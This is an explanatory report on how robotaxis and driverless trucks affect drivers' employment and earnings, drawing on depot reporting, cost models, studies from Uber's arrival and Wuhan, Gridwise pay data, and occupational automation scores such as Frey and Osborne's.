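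Depot workers have to be near the cars. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) draws on reporting by *Business Insider* to describe a Waymo depot in Nashville that Lyft runs. Workers there inspect, charge and clean the cars and check their tire pressure. One of them, Chauncy Thompson, used to drive for Lyft and much prefers the depot, partly for its regular hours. Jonathan Baines, who drove for more than a decade, also likes the new work better but misses talking to people. Lyft arranged the interviews, so unhappy workers were unlikely to appear in them.

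For *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed an anonymous contractor from Waymo's San Francisco depots, who gave a much worse account that included removing human feces from back seats. Reist's outlet, Bay Area Current, is openly hostile to Waymo and calls its cars "job stealers". Neither set of interviews is a fair sample of depot workers, but both describe the same chores.

Other workers, called field support agents, go out to cars that are stuck. They change flat tires, meet the fire department after a collision and help stranded passengers. Kaplan and colleagues found that many of them were former safety drivers. On July 4, 2026, fireworks and traffic jams in San Francisco drained the batteries of many driverless cars, which then made the jams worse, according to Guillaud (2026), in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis*. A driver can leave the queue to find a charger when the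 battery runs low, but someone has to retrieve a robotaxi once it is stranded.

### How many drivers the new workers replace

Hours of work per 100 rides are a fair way to compare the two kinds of service. A ride-hailing driver who averages two rides an hour works 50 hours per 100 rides. In February 2026, Waymo's remote agents together worked about 11,800 hours a week while its cars gave a little over 400,000 rides a week, or about 3 hours per 100 rides. Four stops per 100 rides, at five minutes each, would take only 20 minutes. The agents must either spend most of their time waiting or give a lot of help that California's count leaves out.

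Depot work is harder to estimate. Waymo and Lyft planned to open a second Nashville depot in October 2026, Waymo's largest yet, with about 70 full-time workers. Landymore does not give the number of cars the depot will serve, so the table shows three possible numbers, assuming each car gives 166 rides a week, as Waymo's California cars did in September.

| Work | Hours per 100 rides |
|---|---|
| Ride-hailing drivers | 50 |
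| Waymo's remote assistance | 3 |
| Depot with 70 workers and 100 cars | 17 |
| Depot with 70 workers and 200 cars | 8 |
| Depot with 70 workers and 300 cars | 6 |

On these figures, a robotaxi service needs 60% to 83% fewer hours of work than human drivers do for the same rides. Counting roadside crews and customer support would lower both percentages somewhat.

The George Washington University group arrived at a similar range by a different method. In *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024) built cost models of a traditional taxi company and a robotaxi company, using 27 expert interviews, their own observations and company documents. They found that labor remained a significant cost for robotaxis, so some work does shift, as the title of the earlier paper suggested. But they estimated that if the work moved from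 taxis to robotaxis, the number of frontline jobs would fall by 57% to 76%.

Early robotaxi companies needed more workers per car. Guillaud, citing the *New York Times*, writes that Cruise had 1.5 workers for every car. That would still be fewer than the two full-time drivers whose work a Waymo in California now does, and Waymo probably has far fewer workers per car than Cruise did.

The 2024 model also implies that the remaining jobs would be better paid on the whole, since the wage distribution shifts upward. George Washington University's *Systems Engineering Team Reveals How Automated Vehicles Are Transforming Labor* (2023) cites the special training that field support agents and remote workers need as evidence of new mid-skill work. But if 57% to 76% of the jobs disappear, average pay would have to rise to 2.3 to 4.2 times its old level for workers as a group to earn as much as before.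 Cleaning and charging cars is very unlikely to pay that well.

The new jobs also go to only some of the people who lose the old ones. Half of the workers at the second Nashville depot, about 35 people, were to be former ride-hailing drivers. Waymo had more than 100 cars in Nashville in September. If those cars become as busy as the ones in California, they will do the work of more than 200 full-time drivers, or more than 400 who drive 20 hours a week. A Nashville driver would have to move to Arizona or Michigan to apply to be a remote agent.

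Part-time drivers have the least to gain from the new jobs. Nearly all of Lyft's drivers work less than 20 hours a week, and many fit driving around another job or children, which they couldn't do with a full-time depot shift. Kaplan and colleagues noted in 2023 that taxi and ride-hailing drivers are often immigrants and members of racial minorities who cannot get full-time wage work, and questioned whether these drivers could realistically move into the new jobs.

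### Whether passengers miss the driver

By the task-based argument, more drivers would keep their jobs if passengers were willing to pay for the tasks that nobody does in a robotaxi. One expert told Kaplan and colleagues that hardly any technology can replace "people helping people". Some robotaxis have automatic ramps and wheelchair restraints, but passengers' disabilities vary so widely that designing a car for all of them could cost too much.

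A survey in Kaplan's doctoral dissertation, *AI Behind the Wheel*, seems to support the drivers' view. In October 2021, 1,694 people in the Washington, D.C., area chose between imaginary trips by different kinds of transport. On average, they would pay extra for a driverless vehicle only if an attendant was aboard.

Passengers in San Francisco have since behaved differently. About a quarter of ride-hailing spending in Waymo's service area there has gone to Waymo, even though its fares are higher and its cars have no attendant. These purchases are better evidence than survey answers about a service few respondents had tried. The driver's absence also appeals to some passengers. Kaplan and colleagues cite a study of a pilot program in which some women preferred a car without a driver because taxi or ride-hailing drivers had assaulted them.

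We can't tell from Waymo's share of spending what happens to passengers who need help, because they are more likely to have booked a human driver. Those passengers lose little as long as both services exist, but they would lose a lot if robotaxis took so much of the ordinary work that few drivers stayed on. A robotaxi company could put an attendant in some cars, but the attendant would have to be there for the whole ride and cost about as much as a driver. Attendants are therefore likely only where somebody, such as a city's transport service for disabled people, pays specifically for the help. Such funding could keep some drivers in work, though far fewer than now drive people to airports and restaurants.

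### Truck drivers

The task-based argument is stronger for trucks, because a truck driver's other tasks are harder to move to a depot and because trucks make several different kinds of trip. Gittleman and Monaco, who both worked at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, used these points in *Truck-Driving Jobs* (2020) to argue that reports of millions of jobs about to disappear were exaggerated. They added that many such reports started with too high a count of jobs, because the writers misread the official categories.

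*Automation Isn't About to Make Truckers Obsolete* (Gittleman and Monaco, 2019) listed the work drivers do besides driving, such as securing cargo, keeping logs and dealing with customers. A sensor can detect a low tire or an unbalanced load, but a person has to fix it. To estimate how many drivers Level 4 trucks put at risk, Gittleman and Monaco looked at long highway runs, where developers were concentrating. About a quarter of heavy trucks were used for hauls of 201 miles or more, so they put roughly 450,000 drivers at risk. White House economists had estimated at least 1.34 million in 2016.

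The sociologist Steve Viscelli reached a lower figure in *Driverless?* (2018), for which he interviewed engineers, trucking firms and drivers and considered six ways companies might use the technology. He thought companies would most likely have a local driver bring a trailer to a yard beside the interstate, a driverless truck haul it to a similar yard near its destination, and another local driver finish the trip. He counted only long-distance jobs with few specialized tasks, which excluded tankers and other special equipment, and found 294,000 at risk out of about 2.1 million.

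| Kind of work | Drivers | Average yearly pay | Viscelli's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long distance, full loads for one customer | 211,000 | $46,641–$53,690 | Significant losses |
| Long distance, mixed loads | 51,000 | $69,208 | Significant losses |
| Long distance, parcels | 32,000 | $59,660 | Significant losses |
| Ports | 75,000 | $28,783 (contractors), $35,000 (employees) | Uncertain |
| Local pickup and delivery | 877,670 | $35,610 | Strong growth |
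| New yards beside highways | 100,000 or more | Unknown | Strong growth |

Viscelli thought cheaper freight and online shopping might create more local jobs than automation destroyed. But the 294,000 jobs at risk pay about $54,500 on average, so it would take about three local jobs at $35,610 to replace the pay of two. He expected drivers at the new yards to work in conditions like those at the ports, where contractors wait long periods without pay. He thus forecast perhaps as many trucking jobs as before but worse ones, nearly the reverse of Kaplan's forecast for taxis.

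The trade website SupplyChainBrain has reported the opposite, that short-haul drivers earn more than long-haul drivers, who make around $47,000. The two accounts probably describe different local jobs. Most of Viscelli's local drivers deliver things like packages and flowers, often in light trucks, while a short-haul driver of a heavy truck needs the same license as a long-haul driver. A displaced long-haul driver who finds local work in a heavy truck may take no pay cut, and would sleep at home.

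These estimates assume that highways are easy for a machine and city streets are hard. Viscelli reported in 2018 that driverless trucks might need several decades before they could routinely handle local streets. Waymo's taxis, however, carried the public on local streets for about five years before they offered freeway rides. A loaded truck is much harder to stop and turn than a taxi, and Aurora's driverless trucks still work on long interstate routes, as Viscelli expected. But if driverless trucks can eventually handle city streets, the local jobs he expected to grow would also be at risk, leaving only the loading, paperwork and repairs. Customers' own warehouse staff could do much of that.

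Drivers may leave the job before it is clear which of their tasks will remain. Salman (2025), in *End of the Road?*, found that commercial driver licensing and truck-driving employment had fallen more in the parts of the United States most exposed to driverless vehicles. The drivers who stayed there worked longer hours and participated less in the mortgage market than less exposed drivers nearby. Driverless trucks had made very few trips by then, so they cannot have taken these jobs directly. Salman's explanation is that drivers expect the trucks to take their jobs.

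## What has happened to drivers' pay and numbers

American taxi drivers had already faced a major disruption in the 2010s, when Uber and Lyft spread across the country. Economists have far better data on that period than on robotaxis, and the data show which drivers lose when a new competitor arrives. The precedent is imperfect because the apps brought in hundreds of thousands of new drivers, while robotaxis bring in none.

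### What Uber did to taxi drivers

Uber had opened in 70 US metropolitan areas by 2014 and in 330 by 2019. Because it reached them in different years, researchers could compare drivers in places with and without Uber. The Oxford economists Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey did this for the 50 largest metropolitan areas, using a yearly Census Bureau household survey. *New Study Finds Uber Doesn’t Put Taxi Drivers Out of Work* (Morris, 2017) reports that Uber's arrival raised the number of both employed and self-employed drivers, but that employed taxi drivers earned up to 10% less. The economists thought the higher earnings of Uber's own drivers made up for this loss, and they questioned whether cities should restrict Uber to protect workers.

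Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2024), in *Driving the Gig Economy*, doubt that these figures describe the people who drove taxis before Uber came. The count of all drivers includes newcomers, and the pay figure covers only employees. In 2010 the taxi and limousine industry had about 42,000 employed drivers and 163,000 self-employed ones, so the pay figure leaves out about four in five of the pre-Uber drivers, who had the most to lose.

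Abraham and colleagues instead followed individual drivers through tax records from 2010 to 2016. They linked self-employed drivers' returns to records of their wages from other jobs, and identified when Uber reached each driver's area. They counted people who had driven in both 2009 and 2010 as established drivers, and split them into two roughly equal groups by whether they made more or less than $12,000 a year after expenses. The table compares each group, four years after Uber's arrival, with similar drivers in places Uber had not reached.

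| Established drivers | Cities with no limit on taxi numbers | Cities with a limit | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners: extra chance of quitting in a given year | 6.6 points | about 4.4 points | about 1.3 points |
| High earners: extra chance of quitting | none | none | none |
| Low earners who stayed: yearly earnings | $600 lower | no change | slightly higher |
| High earners who stayed: yearly earnings | $1,200 lower | about $400 lower | slightly higher |

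According to the summary in NBER's *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment* (2024), drivers who made little from taxis often quit, and few of them took other jobs. Some were probably retiring. Drivers who depended on the work stayed and earned less, almost 7% less in cities without limits. They also seem to have worked longer hours. Established drivers in those cities drove about 80 more miles a week, which might take four or five hours. Abraham and colleagues inferred the miles from the expenses drivers claimed, however, and call this part of their work suggestive.

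The smaller losses in cities that limited taxi numbers are surprising, because new drivers entered there at least as fast as elsewhere. The most likely reason is that these cities had too few taxis, so the new drivers mostly carried people who previously couldn't get one. In cities that already had plenty of taxis, new drivers took more of the established drivers' passengers. Drivers' losses from robotaxis should likewise depend on how many robotaxi passengers would otherwise have ridden with a driver.

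Yearly earnings also exclude the money some owners lost on their taxi permits. In cities such as New York and Chicago, a taxi needed a permit called a medallion, which owners could sell. Medallion prices collapsed after Uber arrived, and some drivers who had borrowed against theirs owed more than the permits were worth. An owner could lose the equivalent of years of income this way while earning about as much from driving as before.

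The number of self-employed taxi and ride-hailing businesses, nearly all of them with a single driver, grew from just over 200,000 in 2013 to more than 1.3 million in 2019. Between 2013 and 2016, the share of new drivers born in the United States rose from 31% to 58%, and the share who also had a wage job rose from 52% to 75%. In 2016 the average new driver made only $2,110 from driving, after expenses.

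Driving also became a fallback for people who lost other jobs. Abraham and colleagues found that people who had just lost a job in a mass layoff were much more likely to start driving once Uber had been in their area for a few years. If robotaxis shrink the market for human drivers, people laid off from warehouses, for example, may find that driving no longer pays enough to be worthwhile. Counts of displaced drivers would not include them because they never started driving.

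### Taxi incomes in Wuhan

The strongest study of robotaxis' effect on pay comes from Wuhan, where Baidu runs its Apollo Go service. Yu and colleagues collected more than 200,000 daily observations of taxi drivers and their incomes, and estimated that the arrival of robotaxis cut the average driver's daily income by 10.9%. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. If incomes fell by 13% among drivers facing robotaxis and by 2% among other drivers, for example, the estimated effect would be a fall of 11 percentage points.

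Yu and colleagues also surveyed the taxi drivers and found that robotaxis had led them to work longer hours under more stress, and had made them less satisfied with the job and more eager to find another. If drivers worked 5% longer for 10.9% less money, their hourly income fell by about 15%. The survey is weaker evidence than the income data because Apollo Go was the subject of a national controversy in 2024 and drivers had a strong incentive to blame it.

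A 10.9% fall is large given how few robotaxis there were. Wuhan had 18,000 licensed taxis and tens of thousands of ride-hailing cars in 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *In Wuhan, driverless taxis offer a peek into the future*. Fortune (2024) reported that the taxis alone employed an estimated 24,000 drivers. A year later, Baidu had only a little over 1,000 robotaxis across all its cities, so robotaxis can't have made up more than about 3% of Wuhan's cars for hire.

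Two features of the market could explain a fall this size. First, robotaxi rides were extremely cheap. Zhang and Zhou (2024) write in *Baidu’s Robotaxi Service Gathers Steam in Wuhan With Low Prices Amid Challenges* that in July 2024 two reporters paid 5.1 yuan for a 12-kilometer trip that cost 29 yuan in an ordinary taxi. Second, a driver's costs stay the same when his fares fall. If he takes 400 yuan in fares and spends 200 on renting and charging the cab, a 5.5% drop in fares loses him 22 yuan, which is 11% of what he takes home.

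The estimate partly measures the effect of an 82% discount, which Baidu can't offer forever. Waymo has charged more than Uber and Lyft, so there is no good reason to expect the same loss in San Francisco.

Sun, Jing and colleagues, in *The effect of technological innovation on taxi-driver profession*, date large-scale commercial service in Wuhan to May 2024, but Baidu had been charging for driverless rides in parts of the city since August 2022. If robotaxis were already taking some fares before May 2024, comparing the periods before and after that date understates their effect.

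Other pressures on taxi drivers could make the estimated effect too big. China's registered ride-hailing drivers rose from 4.4 million to 7 million in two years, and Khaleej Times quoted one in Wuhan who had started driving part-time when construction work dried up. Difference-in-differences removes this influx from the result only if it hit the comparison drivers equally hard. Another city may have had a milder construction slump, while drivers elsewhere in Wuhan may have lost income to taxis that moved there to avoid the robotaxis. The effect's direction is believable, but its size is much less certain, and the estimate covers only the short run.

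### Hourly pay in American cities

No comparable study exists for the United States. The most detailed figures come from Gridwise, whose app drivers use to track their work across several platforms. Its records cover more than 800 million trips and $8.5 billion in earnings. Economists have used them, for instance, to study a Seattle minimum-pay law that doubled delivery workers' base pay per task. Tips and the number of available tasks fell, and monthly earnings did not rise, according to NBER's *Impact of Minimum Pay Rules on Gig Delivery Drivers*. Pay per trip, per hour and per month can move in different directions.

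The table combines three of Gridwise's comparisons of robotaxi cities with the rest of the country. The figures for the year to July 2025 come from The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*, those for late 2025 from the same site's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare*, and the fee figures from Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*. The platform's fee is the part of the fare that a company such as Uber or Lyft keeps.

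| Area | Hourly pay, July 2024 to July 2025 | Hourly pay, Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | Platform's fee as a share of the fare, Q2 2024 to Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −6.9% | −1.7% | −46.3% |
| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −3.7% | −3.3% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% | −0.4% | −12.9% |
| Austin | −5.3% | no fall | −18.4% |
| Atlanta | | no fall | −28.7% |
| National comparison | +1.0% | +1.8% | +6.9% |

In its January report, Gridwise (2026) also found that drivers in the five cities completed 5.3% fewer trips per hour than a year earlier, compared with 2.6% fewer nationwide. In Los Angeles, trips per hour fell by nearly 10%. Quartz reports that the share of time drivers spent with a passenger aboard fell by 2.5% in the robotaxi cities and 2.1% nationally, a very small difference.

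Drivers describe much larger losses. The drivers' union in Atlanta complains of longer waits, fewer fares and lower pay, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). Some veteran drivers in Austin told The Rideshare Guy that their earnings had dropped by 30% to 40% in a year. Waymo had only about 100 cars in Austin at the time. If each gave 24 rides a day, as the California cars did later, they gave about 2,400 rides a day. That could explain a 35% loss only if the whole city took about 7,000 rides a day, and a metropolitan area of more than two million people surely takes many more. Those drivers may well have lost a third of their income, but Waymo probably caused only a small part of that loss.

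### San Francisco's fee cuts

By mid-2026 the trend in San Francisco seemed to have reversed. Gridwise found that drivers there earned 16% more per quarter than two years earlier. The median fare was unchanged at $16.95, but the platform's median fee had fallen from $3.10 to $1.64 per trip. Across all five robotaxi cities the fee fell by 14%, while nationally it rose by 19%.

The lower fee can explain much of the 16% increase. If a driver used to get about $12 of a $16.95 fare and the whole $1.46 cut in the platform's fee went to her, her pay per trip rose by about 12%. The rest could have come from longer hours or from bonuses, which nearly tripled in the robotaxi cities, from 50 cents a trip to $1.43. After inflation of around 3% a year over those two years, the 16% increase is worth about 9%.

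The earlier figures measured hourly pay, and this one measures quarterly earnings, so both can be right. A driver who earns 2% less per hour but works 10% more hours takes home about 8% more.

Average earnings can also rise because the lowest earners leave. If five drivers make $2,000 a quarter and five make $8,000, the average is $5,000. If two of the low earners quit, the average for the remaining eight is $5,750, which is 15% higher even though nobody earns more. The low earners were the ones who quit after Uber arrived, so this may explain some of San Francisco's increase.

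It is harder to say why Uber and Lyft took less. One explanation is that they had to hold fares down to compete with Waymo but still needed enough drivers to keep waiting times short, so they cut their own share. This fits San Francisco, where Waymo has its largest fleet and around 30% of spending. But in the other cities, the fee cuts were larger where Waymo's fleet is smaller, with the largest cut in Atlanta, followed by Austin, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Los Angeles is a much larger market than Atlanta, so Waymo may have a smaller share of rides there, but competition from Waymo is clearly not the whole explanation. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars are on Uber's own app, which should if anything have made Uber less worried about them.

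Platforms also change drivers' pay for reasons unrelated to robotaxis. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026), a study of tens of thousands of Lyft drivers, found that an earnings guarantee led them to work more hours each week, with an increase about 26% larger for full-time drivers than for part-time ones. A driver's quarterly earnings could therefore rise after such a change even in a city without robotaxis.

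If fee cuts protected San Francisco's drivers, then drivers in Los Angeles, where the fee hardly changed, should have done worse, and they seem to have. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reported in October that Gridwise's data show drivers there working less, and earning less overall, since Waymo arrived. But Los Angeles also had destructive wildfires in January 2025 and large protests that summer, which could have reduced ride-hailing even without Waymo.

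Gridwise warns that its comparison of market trends "can't separate the effect of AV service from other market factors". Pay was also falling in many places that had no robotaxis. Gig workers' earnings fell in 12 of 15 large US metropolitan areas in 2025, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*. Waymo was in only five metropolitan areas at the end of that year, so at least seven of the 12 had no Waymo service. Robotaxis also start in big, mostly warm cities with many technology workers or tourists, where ride-hailing markets might have moved differently from the national average even without robotaxis.

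### Whether Waymo's riders left Uber

Another way to look for lost work is to follow passengers. The research firm YipitData used emailed receipts to compare 268 regular Uber riders who first tried Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025 with 9,493 who never did. All lived in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area or Phoenix. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) gives the average number of rides per person in the first half of each year.

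| Riders | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change in all rides | Change in Uber rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started using Waymo | 22.8 | 25.3 | +11.0% | −13.8% |
| Never used Waymo | 12.9 | 11.4 | −11.6% | −13.2% |

The two groups cut back on Uber by nearly the same amount, so those who started using Waymo seem to have taken Waymo trips in addition to their Uber trips, not in place of them. They took 25 rides each in early 2026, compared with about 20 if they had followed the other group's trend. On the face of it, around five Waymo rides per person were new trips, which supports Goldman Sachs' assumption that robotaxis take few bookings from human drivers.

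People chose whether to try Waymo, however, and their choice may have coincided with other changes in their lives. Someone who sells her car or starts a job across town will take more rides of every kind, and may try Waymo for the same reason. Without Waymo, she might have taken more Uber trips than before, not 13.8% fewer. The similar fall in Uber use would then hide real losses for Uber's drivers. YipitData calls its result an association rather than a causal estimate, and notes that the Waymo users had already been taking 72% more Uber trips than the others. There were only 268 Waymo users, so a difference of several percentage points in either direction could be due to chance.

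*Beyond Automation*, a study in Asia by Shen, Liang and colleagues, dealt more convincingly with the problem that riders choose whether to take a robotaxi. It used records from a large ride-hailing platform whose customers could request an ordinary car and a robotaxi at the same time. They got whichever was available, so chance largely decided who rode in a robotaxi. People who had ridden in one took 23.2% more rides a week on the platform afterwards, and even the rides they took without requesting a robotaxi rose by 10.2%.

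Much of that is good news only for human drivers on that platform. Some customers used several platforms, and after a robotaxi ride they gave more of their business to this one in areas where it had robotaxis and less in areas where it did not. Shen and colleagues also found more rides among customers loyal to the platform, which suggests some new demand. But they could not observe passengers hailing taxis in the street. A passenger who switched from street taxis to the app would appear in these records as new demand, even though a taxi driver in Wuhan had lost the fare.

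The two Asian results are therefore compatible. Robotaxis can bring a platform more customers while cutting the incomes of drivers outside it. In San Francisco, robotaxis provide between one in seven and one in four rides, but the hourly pay of human drivers fell by only 1.7% in the year to late 2025. If robotaxis had taken all those rides from human drivers, and the number of drivers had stayed the same, pay should have fallen much further. So either many of the rides were new, or many drivers had stopped driving.

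### Why official counts cannot show the losses

Official figures are of little help in establishing how many drivers there are. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 204,200 taxi and ride-hailing jobs in 2025, less than a sixth of the number of self-employed drivers' businesses in the Census Bureau's tax data for 2019.

Much of the gap comes from how the two sources count. The tax data include anyone who took in at least $1,000 during the year, even if they drove only in March, while household surveys mostly count people who consider driving their current work. Surveys also tend to miss self-employment. Abraham and colleagues note that the government's main monthly household survey captured little of the growth in drivers that appears in tax records. Surveys that largely missed hundreds of thousands of drivers entering the work could easily miss some of them leaving.

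Tax records have also become less complete. Through 2016, most large platforms voluntarily reported each driver's pay to the Internal Revenue Service, but from 2017 many reported only drivers who received more than $20,000. This is one reason Abraham and colleagues ended their study when they did. The best data on drivers therefore end before robotaxis began carrying the public in 2020.

Uber and Lyft know how many people drive in San Francisco each week, but the figures they publish are much broader. Uber paid $20.8 billion to some 8.8 million drivers and couriers in the second quarter of 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review. That is about $2,360 each for the quarter, or $180 a week, a low average that mostly reflects how many of them work part-time. A worldwide total can keep rising while drivers in five American cities lose business. Uber's chief executive expects to have more human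 drivers for several years yet, which could also be true of the company as a whole but not of San Francisco.

### How contract drivers lose work

Uber pays contract drivers only for the trips they make, so a loss of business lowers their pay first. Anyone with a suitable car can usually start driving, and drivers can quit without notice, so the number of drivers adjusts later.

Suppose passengers in a city order 1,000 rides an hour from 500 human drivers, who get $12 a ride. Each driver completes two rides and earns $24 an hour. Robotaxis then take 100 of those rides. The same 500 drivers now share 900 rides, and each earns $21.60 an hour, 10% less.

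At $21.60, some drivers would rather spend the evening at home. Once 50 have stopped driving, the other 450 are back to two rides and $24 an hour each. Hourly pay is then the same as before, but drivers as a group earn $10,800 an hour instead of $12,000, entirely because fewer of them are working. A fall in hourly pay is therefore an early sign that may fade, and a recovery like San Francisco's doesn't prove that drivers got their work back.

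Few of the 50 need to have been pushed out, because many ride-hailing drivers quit within a year anyway. If half the drivers in a city leave each year for their own reasons and nobody replaces them, their number falls by 10% in about two months. A platform can therefore shrink its human workforce that quickly just by recruiting less. People who would have signed up also lose out, but they have no earlier driving income to compare, and they don't appear in Gridwise's data. Something similar may already be happening in trucking, where the number of new commercial licenses has fallen most in the areas most exposed to driverless trucks.

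Full-time drivers adjust much less easily. They have car loans and insurance to pay and often no second job, so they are likely to respond to lower pay by working longer. Established taxi drivers did this after Uber arrived, and drivers in Wuhan reported doing the same. Their extra hours keep more cars on the road, which holds down hourly pay for everyone. Average pay can recover once enough part-timers have left, but until then a full-time driver may work sixty hours a week for many months.

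A platform that has both robotaxis and human-driven cars also decides which gets each ride. In a working paper described by UCLA Anderson Review, Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin argue that a badly managed transition to a mixed fleet can lower drivers' incomes and worsen service to passengers. An earlier model by Castro and a different co-author, discussed by Shen and colleagues, implies that if unions won higher pay for human drivers, those drivers could get fewer rides, because the platform would buy more robotaxis. Uber's large orders for driverless cars make this a practical concern, but in San Francisco the platforms have so far given up part of their own fee to pay drivers more.

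## Where drivers rank in scores of which jobs AI can do

In 2013 two Oxford researchers estimated an 89% probability that computers could take over taxi driving. In 2026 some websites rated drivers among the workers safest from AI, although Waymo's cars were by then giving half a million rides a week. The ratings differ so much mainly because they cover different technologies.

### How Frey and Osborne scored 702 occupations

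The 89% comes from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), the best-known attempt to score every occupation. The paper uses a US Department of Labor database that lists each occupation's tasks and rates the skills it needs. Merging similar entries and dropping incomplete ones left 702 occupations, which covered 97% of US jobs.

Frey and Osborne labeled 70 of the occupations by hand, choosing only ones they felt sure about. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read each job description and asked whether the latest computer-controlled equipment could do every task in the job, given enough data. They marked the job 1 for yes or 0 for no. Taxi drivers, delivery drivers and transit bus drivers got a 1, as did cashiers and accountants. Doctors, lawyers and hairdressers got a 0.

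They then picked nine traits from the database that they expected would remain hard for machines for another decade or two. Three concern dexterity and work in cramped spaces, and two concern originality and the fine arts. The other four are noticing how people feel, negotiating, persuading, and caring for others.

Next they trained a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples how to label new ones. For an occupation with traits *x*, it estimates a value *f*(*x*) and turns it into a probability:

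*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*(*x*)))

A value of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a value of 2 gives 88% and a value of −2 gives 12%. The method, called a Gaussian process, gives similar values to occupations with similar traits. For an occupation unlike any of the labeled ones, the probability moves toward 50%.

To test the classifier, they trained it on a random half of the labeled occupations, scored the other half, and repeated this 100 times. Given one occupation labeled 1 and another labeled 0, the classifier scored the first higher about 89% of the time. A simpler model, in which each trait adds or subtracts a fixed amount, did so 83% of the time.

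Finally, they scored all 702 occupations, including the original 70, assuming that some of their labels were wrong. Several of the classifier's scores contradicted those labels. Waiters, labeled 0, scored 94%, and surveyors, labeled 1, scored 38%. Occupations scoring above 70% accounted for 47% of US jobs, the figure that made the study famous.

The test compared the classifier only with the researchers' own opinions, so it can't show whether those opinions were right. None of the nine traits concerns driving. Self-driving cars affected the scores only through the hand labels, and the rest of a driver's score depends on how little persuasion, originality, dexterity or care for others the job seems to need. The scores for driving jobs are therefore rather uneven.

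| Occupation | Hand label | Probability | Rank among 702 (702 is most at risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver/sales workers | none | 98% | 674 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 1 | 89% | 531 |
| School bus drivers | none | 89% | 525 |
| Heavy truck drivers | none | 79% | 431 |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | 1 | 69% | 380 |
| Transit and intercity bus drivers | 1 | 67% | 372 |
| Ambulance drivers and attendants | none | 25% | 227 |

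Ambulance drivers score much lower than taxi drivers, though they use the same streets, probably because they look after patients. School bus drivers look after children, yet they score well above transit bus drivers. White House economists ranked transit bus drivers higher in their 2016 estimates.

Taxi drivers ranked above about 75% of occupations, but not near the very top, where telemarketers and hand sewers were. Truck drivers ranked above 61%. Transit bus and delivery drivers ranked close to the middle, and their scores were just under the 70% threshold for high risk.

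### The revision by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn

Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same probability of automation. In a 2016 paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people with the same job title do quite different work. They used an international survey in which adults reported their tasks at work, such as reading, selling, giving presentations or working with their hands.

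The researchers first gave each American in the survey the 2013 probability for that person's occupation. Then they estimated how these probabilities varied with the tasks people reported, and used the result to predict a separate probability for each worker. Only 9% of US workers had a predicted probability above 70%. In a follow-up paper using the same data, that share was 38% when they ignored differences between workers in the same occupation and 9% when they included those differences.

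Much of the drop comes from the 70% cutoff for high risk. If an occupation gets a single score of 75%, all of its workers count as high-risk. If its workers are scored individually and their scores run evenly from 55% to 85%, only half do, though the average is just five points lower, at 70%.

The survey recorded occupations in broad groups, so the paper has no separate figure for taxi drivers. Its argument probably matters less for them than for accountants, because nearly all taxi drivers spend most of the day driving. It matters more for truck drivers, since that title covers both long highway runs and cement deliveries to building sites. Arntz and her colleagues started from the 2013 labels and corrected how risk is spread among workers, but they had no new evidence about what machines could do.

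### Scores built for language models

Frey and Osborne considered all computer-controlled equipment, including Google's cars. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, researchers began to focus on language models. For *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and three colleagues had people and GPT-4 separately sort every task in the Labor Department's database. A task counted as directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it took without lowering quality. If the model would need extra software to do this, the task counted half as much in the paper's main measure.

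Suppose a taxi driver has 16 tasks. A chatbot could halve the time for one, such as writing up an accident, and extra software could do so for two, such as logging trips and answering messages. The driver's score is

(1 + 0.5 × 2) / 16 = 12.5%

Driving adds nothing to the score because a chatbot can't halve the time a trip takes. The formula also doesn't weight tasks by the hours they take, so a few minutes of paperwork can raise the score of someone who drives for eight hours.

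*Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates both each job's exposure to AI and how demanding the AI-related part of the job is, to identify workers whom AI might displace. Most later scores don't distinguish these workers from others exposed to AI.

In 2025 the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, scored 427 occupations from 0 to 1 by how much of their work generative AI could do. Car, taxi and van drivers scored 0.28, higher than about 51% of the occupations, according to Singulariki's *Car, Taxi and Van Drivers*, a web page that reproduces the results.

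The ranking that drew most attention in 2026 was Karpathy's *US Job Market Visualizer*, a weekend project. He had a language model, Google's Gemini Flash, read the government's description of each of 342 occupations and rate from 0 to 10 how much AI would reshape the job. He instructed it to give at least 7 to any job that a person could do entirely on a computer at home, and to treat physical work as having "a natural barrier". His examples put roofers at 0 or 1, nurses at 4 or 5 and software developers at 8 or 9. The model didn't follow his examples exactly. It gave accountants an 8, though he had put them at 6 or 7.

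*An OpenAI cofounder 'vibe coded' an analysis of the U.S. labor market* (Ma, 2026) reports that Karpathy spent two hours on the analysis one Saturday in March and removed the data the next day because people had "wildly misinterpreted" it. Jobs paying over $100,000 a year had an average score of 6.7, compared with 3.4 for jobs paying under $35,000. In 2013 the relationship ran the other way, with low-paid work most at risk.

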